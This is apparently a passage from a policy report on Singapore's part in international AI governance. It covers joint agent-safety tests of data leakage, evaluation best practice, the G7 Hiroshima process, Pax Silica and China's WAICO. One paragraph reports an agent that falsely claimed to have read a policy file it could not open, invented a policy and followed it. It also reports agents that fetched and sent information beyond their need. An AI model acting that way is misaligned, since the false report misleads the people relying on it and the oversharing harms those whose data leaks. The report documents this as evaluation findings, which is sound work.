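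Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for 660 runs in all. A run counted as fully safe if the agent met every applicable safety condition, such as not including a password in an email.

| Share of runs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe, Singapore | 57% | 36% | 14% |
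| Fully safe, South Korea | 35% | 14% | 3% |
| Fully safe and correct, Singapore | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| Fully safe and correct, South Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |

The two institutes ranked the models in the same order, which is some evidence that the ranking is sound. But Singapore found Model A fully safe and correct almost five times as often as South Korea did. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their test set-ups and in the software around the models. A regulator that required a minimum score would therefore have to specify the set-up too.

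Safety is also hard to measure in weak agents because, for example, an agent that fails to write an email cannot leak anything in it. In South Korea's runs, Model C got so little done that 82% of the safety checks did not apply. People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the automated judge on 18% of the safety verdicts at both institutes, but on only 6% or 7% of the correctness verdicts.

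One agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy. It claimed to have read the file, invented a policy and followed that instead. A fuller report in June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 tasks and found that no agent was fully correct and safe across all the scenarios. Agents that completed a task often looked up information they did not need or sent it to the wrong people, failures a company would miss if it checked only whether the work got done.

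### The best-practice document

The network has since turned to written guidance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for network-wide joint tests published up to October 2026 and found none after the agent test. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science). It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for companies or governments.

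The document covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, run each question several times and keep full records. It also recommends comparing an automated judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample. Evaluators who adjust their instructions to get a model's best performance should do so on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise they may be measuring how well they tailored the instructions to those questions.

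Much of this advice matches what the organisers of the joint tests had learned from them. The multilingual and agent tests did not meet the advised standard because their main results came from single runs.

The document does not cover how to build new tests, test safeguards against attack, evaluate agents or measure how likely a model is to misbehave, so it omits much of what Singapore's institute has worked on. It also does not explain how to interpret results, although the founders named this as an area for shared approaches in 2024. An evaluator can therefore follow all the advice and still not know whether a score is good enough for a hospital or a bank.

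Members plan to work on guidance for agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute also published a companion article on testing a complete AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, rather than just the model. The best-practice document recommends Moonshot alongside Inspect, the British testing software, and refers evaluators to IMDA's testing guide. This is modest but concrete evidence for Teo's argument that a small country can influence international practice.

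### Unequal roles and the American absence

Singapore's influence has also drawn criticism. Adan and colleagues examined who designed each joint test and who controlled the computers and models needed to run it. They classed Kenya's part in the multilingual test as "extractive collaboration", their term for contributing labour or data to a test that others design and run. Kenyan staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore ran the models, wrote the grading guide and led the overall analysis.

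Kenya did more in the agent test. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Adan and colleagues still called Kenya's role extractive, because Singapore ran the tasks and Kenya did not control the scoring.

"Extractive" is a harsh word for this evidence. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports, and Adan and colleagues acknowledged that Kenya may have chosen its role or done work that the reports do not mention. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role and is not recorded as having run models in any of the tests. The prompts and both models from the multilingual test are publicly available, so Kenya could also repeat it without Singapore's permission if it had the computing power.

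The criticism of dependence is stronger. The automated judges did badly in Kiswahili, and the Kenyan graders who were best placed to notice had little control over how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues proposed that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. That seems reasonable for a network that promised inclusion, and Singapore is in a good position to pursue it because it has led or co-led all three tests.

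The United States helped lead the pilot, but the full reports on the multilingual and agent tests do not list it as a participant, and neither explains why. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States in its account of the multilingual test either. The country's apparent absence weakens the network's claim to be setting common methods, since most of the leading AI developers are American.

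The United States has taken little part in the joint tests, but it remains a member of the network and continues to influence its methods. The 2026 best-practice document draws heavily on guidance from NIST. American officials also contributed to the analysis of a British-led cybersecurity test that ran alongside the multilingual one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

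## The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the choice among international groupings

Members of the network share the work of testing AI models. Governments that support the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's initiative on advanced AI, take on much less, because its detailed commitments apply to organisations that develop AI. Singapore has supported the process since May 2024. It has also signed a US-led declaration on technology supply chains, and in 2026 China's new AI organisation invited it to join.

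### From principles to company reports

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October, its leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code uses the same 11 headings as the principles and adds detail on how to carry them out. In December, ministers extended the principles to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use (G7, 2023).

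The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* recommends that developers test their systems at several points, especially before release, using independent testers as well as their own staff. They should look for risks including help with making biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. Developers should also publish a report on each significant new release and share information about safety risks with public authorities. The code is voluntary, and many of its actions apply only "as appropriate".

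The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. In response, the OECD opened a questionnaire in February 2025. A company answers every question about its practices, attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and reports again each year. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

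OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD's website lists each company that reports, but the listing does not certify that the company follows the code. The OECD may remove a company whose conduct differs from its report, although someone else would probably have to notice the difference first.

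The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US advocacy group, notes that the early reporters included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. Researchers at Brookings, a US think tank, found that the format made reports hard to compare and that the intended audience was unclear. They recommended stronger verification.

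Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in May 2026, should help with comparison. Model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI now each focus on the questions relevant to their role. OECD (2026) reported at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version. Under the rules for its pilot, the substance of the answers still went unchecked.

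The reports contain public, written answers that a government in Singapore's position can later question a company about. But they are weak evidence of how a company will behave under pressure. OpenAI, for example, had filed a report and was still slow to disclose the Australian breach.

### What a Friends Group member undertakes

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions. *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Singapore among them. Grace Fu, the minister in charge of trade relations, represented Singapore at the launch and said the country was willing to take an active part.

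Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines the group in *Supporters* as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. A member does not promise to write the code into law, test any models or make its companies report to the OECD. The code leaves governments free to apply it in their own ways. Joining therefore requires very little of a government, which probably helps explain the group's growth. It had 57 countries and one region by October 2025, after Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). By March 2026 it had 66 members.

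The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Members presented their AI policies, and the hosts launched a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations, partly to bring more companies into the reporting framework. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 16 founding partners, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

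About half the members attended the second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026. Nine countries sent ministers, but Singapore did not. Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, moderated one of the four discussion rooms, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Singapore's clearest contribution is in the action plan from that meeting. IMDA offered to do three things, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026):

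- work with Japan on matching the Hiroshima code to the guide on generative AI issued by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
- run a workshop with Japan on making the performance and safety of chatbots more transparent
- lead a session on the risks of AI agents, and collect real cases for Singapore's own framework on agents.

The ASEAN project is the most promising of these. IMDA chairs the ASEAN working group that wrote the guide, according to its *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. A crosswalk between the guide and the Hiroshima code could show a Thai or Malaysian company how much of the code it already follows. It would also connect the guide to a code that the G7 wrote without Singapore.

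These offers are useful, but the plan is voluntary and sets no deadlines for them. Any member could have stayed in the group without making an offer, so membership alone shows little beyond support for the G7's principles.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 12 December 2025, was about technology supply chains and investment. Chng Kai Fong of MDDI attended at the United States' invitation. The participants agreed on a non-binding declaration that commits them in general terms to prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

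Singapore signed it. MDDI (2025) implied this by naming Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as the "other signatories". In January 2026, Louis Chua, a member of Parliament, asked what Singapore was contributing, which companies were involved and what targets applied. MDDI (2026) replied that the summit had discussed sectors such as advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The reply did not name any contribution, company or target, or mention AI safety.

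China has proposed a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up. WAICO's aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The founders included Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

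The blogger Mchunu (2026), citing a foreign ministry briefing, reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* that by November China had ratified the agreement and the organisation had 38 founding members. The ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries. Safety is one of the organisation's stated aims, but development seems to be the priority. Joining would be a more formal step for Singapore than signing the Pax Silica declaration.

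Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, all ASEAN members, signed the WAICO agreement in July. All of them except Myanmar were already in the Friends Group, so supporting the G7's code has not stopped countries from joining the Chinese-led body. Joining both WAICO and Pax Silica looks harder. In September, Kazakhstan was the only country in both, according to 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press coverage.

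### Teo's tests for joining

Teo set out Singapore's position on 9 September 2026, after Chua and another member, Neo Kok Beng, asked about the two groupings. She confirmed that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and said ASEAN had no position on either. Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives. In the reply, which MDDI (2026) published, she said that a decision to join any initiative depends on:

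- its objectives
- the substantive areas of common interest
- how it complements Singapore's existing engagements
- Singapore's overall interests.

These tests are sensible but very broad, and Teo did not say how well WAICO met them. She also did not say whether an organisation must work on safety. The government could use the four tests to justify either accepting or declining the invitation.

Teo described a wide range of existing engagements, including Singapore's Cyber Dialogue with the United States, its Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and the digital pillar it started in the Forum of Small States, through which members share experience and build capacity. In July 2026, Teo became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, which has American and Chinese members. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up the commission, and President Paul Kagame of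 Rwanda co-chairs it. Before the first meeting, MDDI (2026) said she would use AI Verify and other Singapore programmes to show that responsible deployment is achievable.

On the same trip to Geneva, Teo spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states. She described what Singapore had learned about adopting AI, beginning with the need for reliable infrastructure and good data (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

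Teo told Parliament that one-to-one comparisons between initiatives were "less meaningful", since each serves a different purpose. Their purposes differ enough that membership of one cannot replace membership of another.

| Grouping | Main subject | Singapore's part by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Safety and governance of advanced AI | Founding member |
| Finnish and Norwegian call on frontier AI | Safety of the most capable models | Supporter |
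| UN Global Dialogue | AI governance in general | Participant |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Using AI for public benefit | Teo is a founding member |
| Pax Silica | Supply chains and investment | Signed the declaration |
| WAICO | Development and governance, with safety among its aims | Invited |

### The arguments for and against many memberships

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, gave the best argument for also joining WAICO. He said membership would give Singapore a greater say in AI governance standards if the organisation does substantial work and operates independently. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy added that Singapore could get technology it cannot develop at home and depend less on the United States and its partners. 商傳媒 reported both views.

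Standards matter to Singapore because its companies sell to customers in many countries. Teo said incompatible standards would make business harder for these companies. In *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, Hao (2026) argued that WAICO could lower some of the costs of adopting AI if it supported compatible standards and wider access to technology.

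Safety is another argument for joining WAICO, since an agreement on reporting dangerous incidents would be much weaker without China. At a Singapore forum on ties with China in September, Tan Kiat How said countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards and how to report incidents. He wanted communication channels to stay open "even when competition is intense" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). But Singapore could pursue such an agreement through its existing dialogue with China, so this is a better argument for talking to China than for joining WAICO.

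One argument against joining many groupings is that their commitments are weak. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP welcomed the Hiroshima process in 2025 but warned that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". They urged the G7 to turn its principles into enforceable law. Their criticism applies at least as strongly to Singapore's other groupings, most of which have less detailed commitments than the Hiroshima code. Each grouping also takes officials' time that could go to testing.

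Milev (2026) argued in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, however, that WAICO does not need authority to shape how countries use AI. If he is right, Singapore cannot treat membership as a harmless courtesy to China.

The more serious objection is that countries are under pressure to choose between groupings. 商傳媒 cited an August Reuters report that the United States was preparing to warn more than ten countries that joining the Chinese framework would exclude them from Pax Silica. China said it opposed forcing countries to take sides. Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, wrote that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to be part of both the US and Chinese technology ecosystems and were finding this harder to do.

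US export rules on chips complicate the choice. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) reported that in November the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement, but the rule also covered Singapore, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration. Teo responded by seeking "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026).

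Kevin Chen of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026) that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone to protect its security interests in advanced chips, even at its partners' expense. This weakens the case for staying out of WAICO to earn American favour, since Singapore's good standing did not spare it. It also makes the reported threat more believable, and Singapore could lose more by being excluded from Pax Silica than WAICO can yet offer.

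Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision on the invitation by early December 2026. Waiting is reasonable, because China was still working to get the organisation running in November. Singapore cannot judge whether the organisation meets Chong's condition of operating independently until it has done some work.
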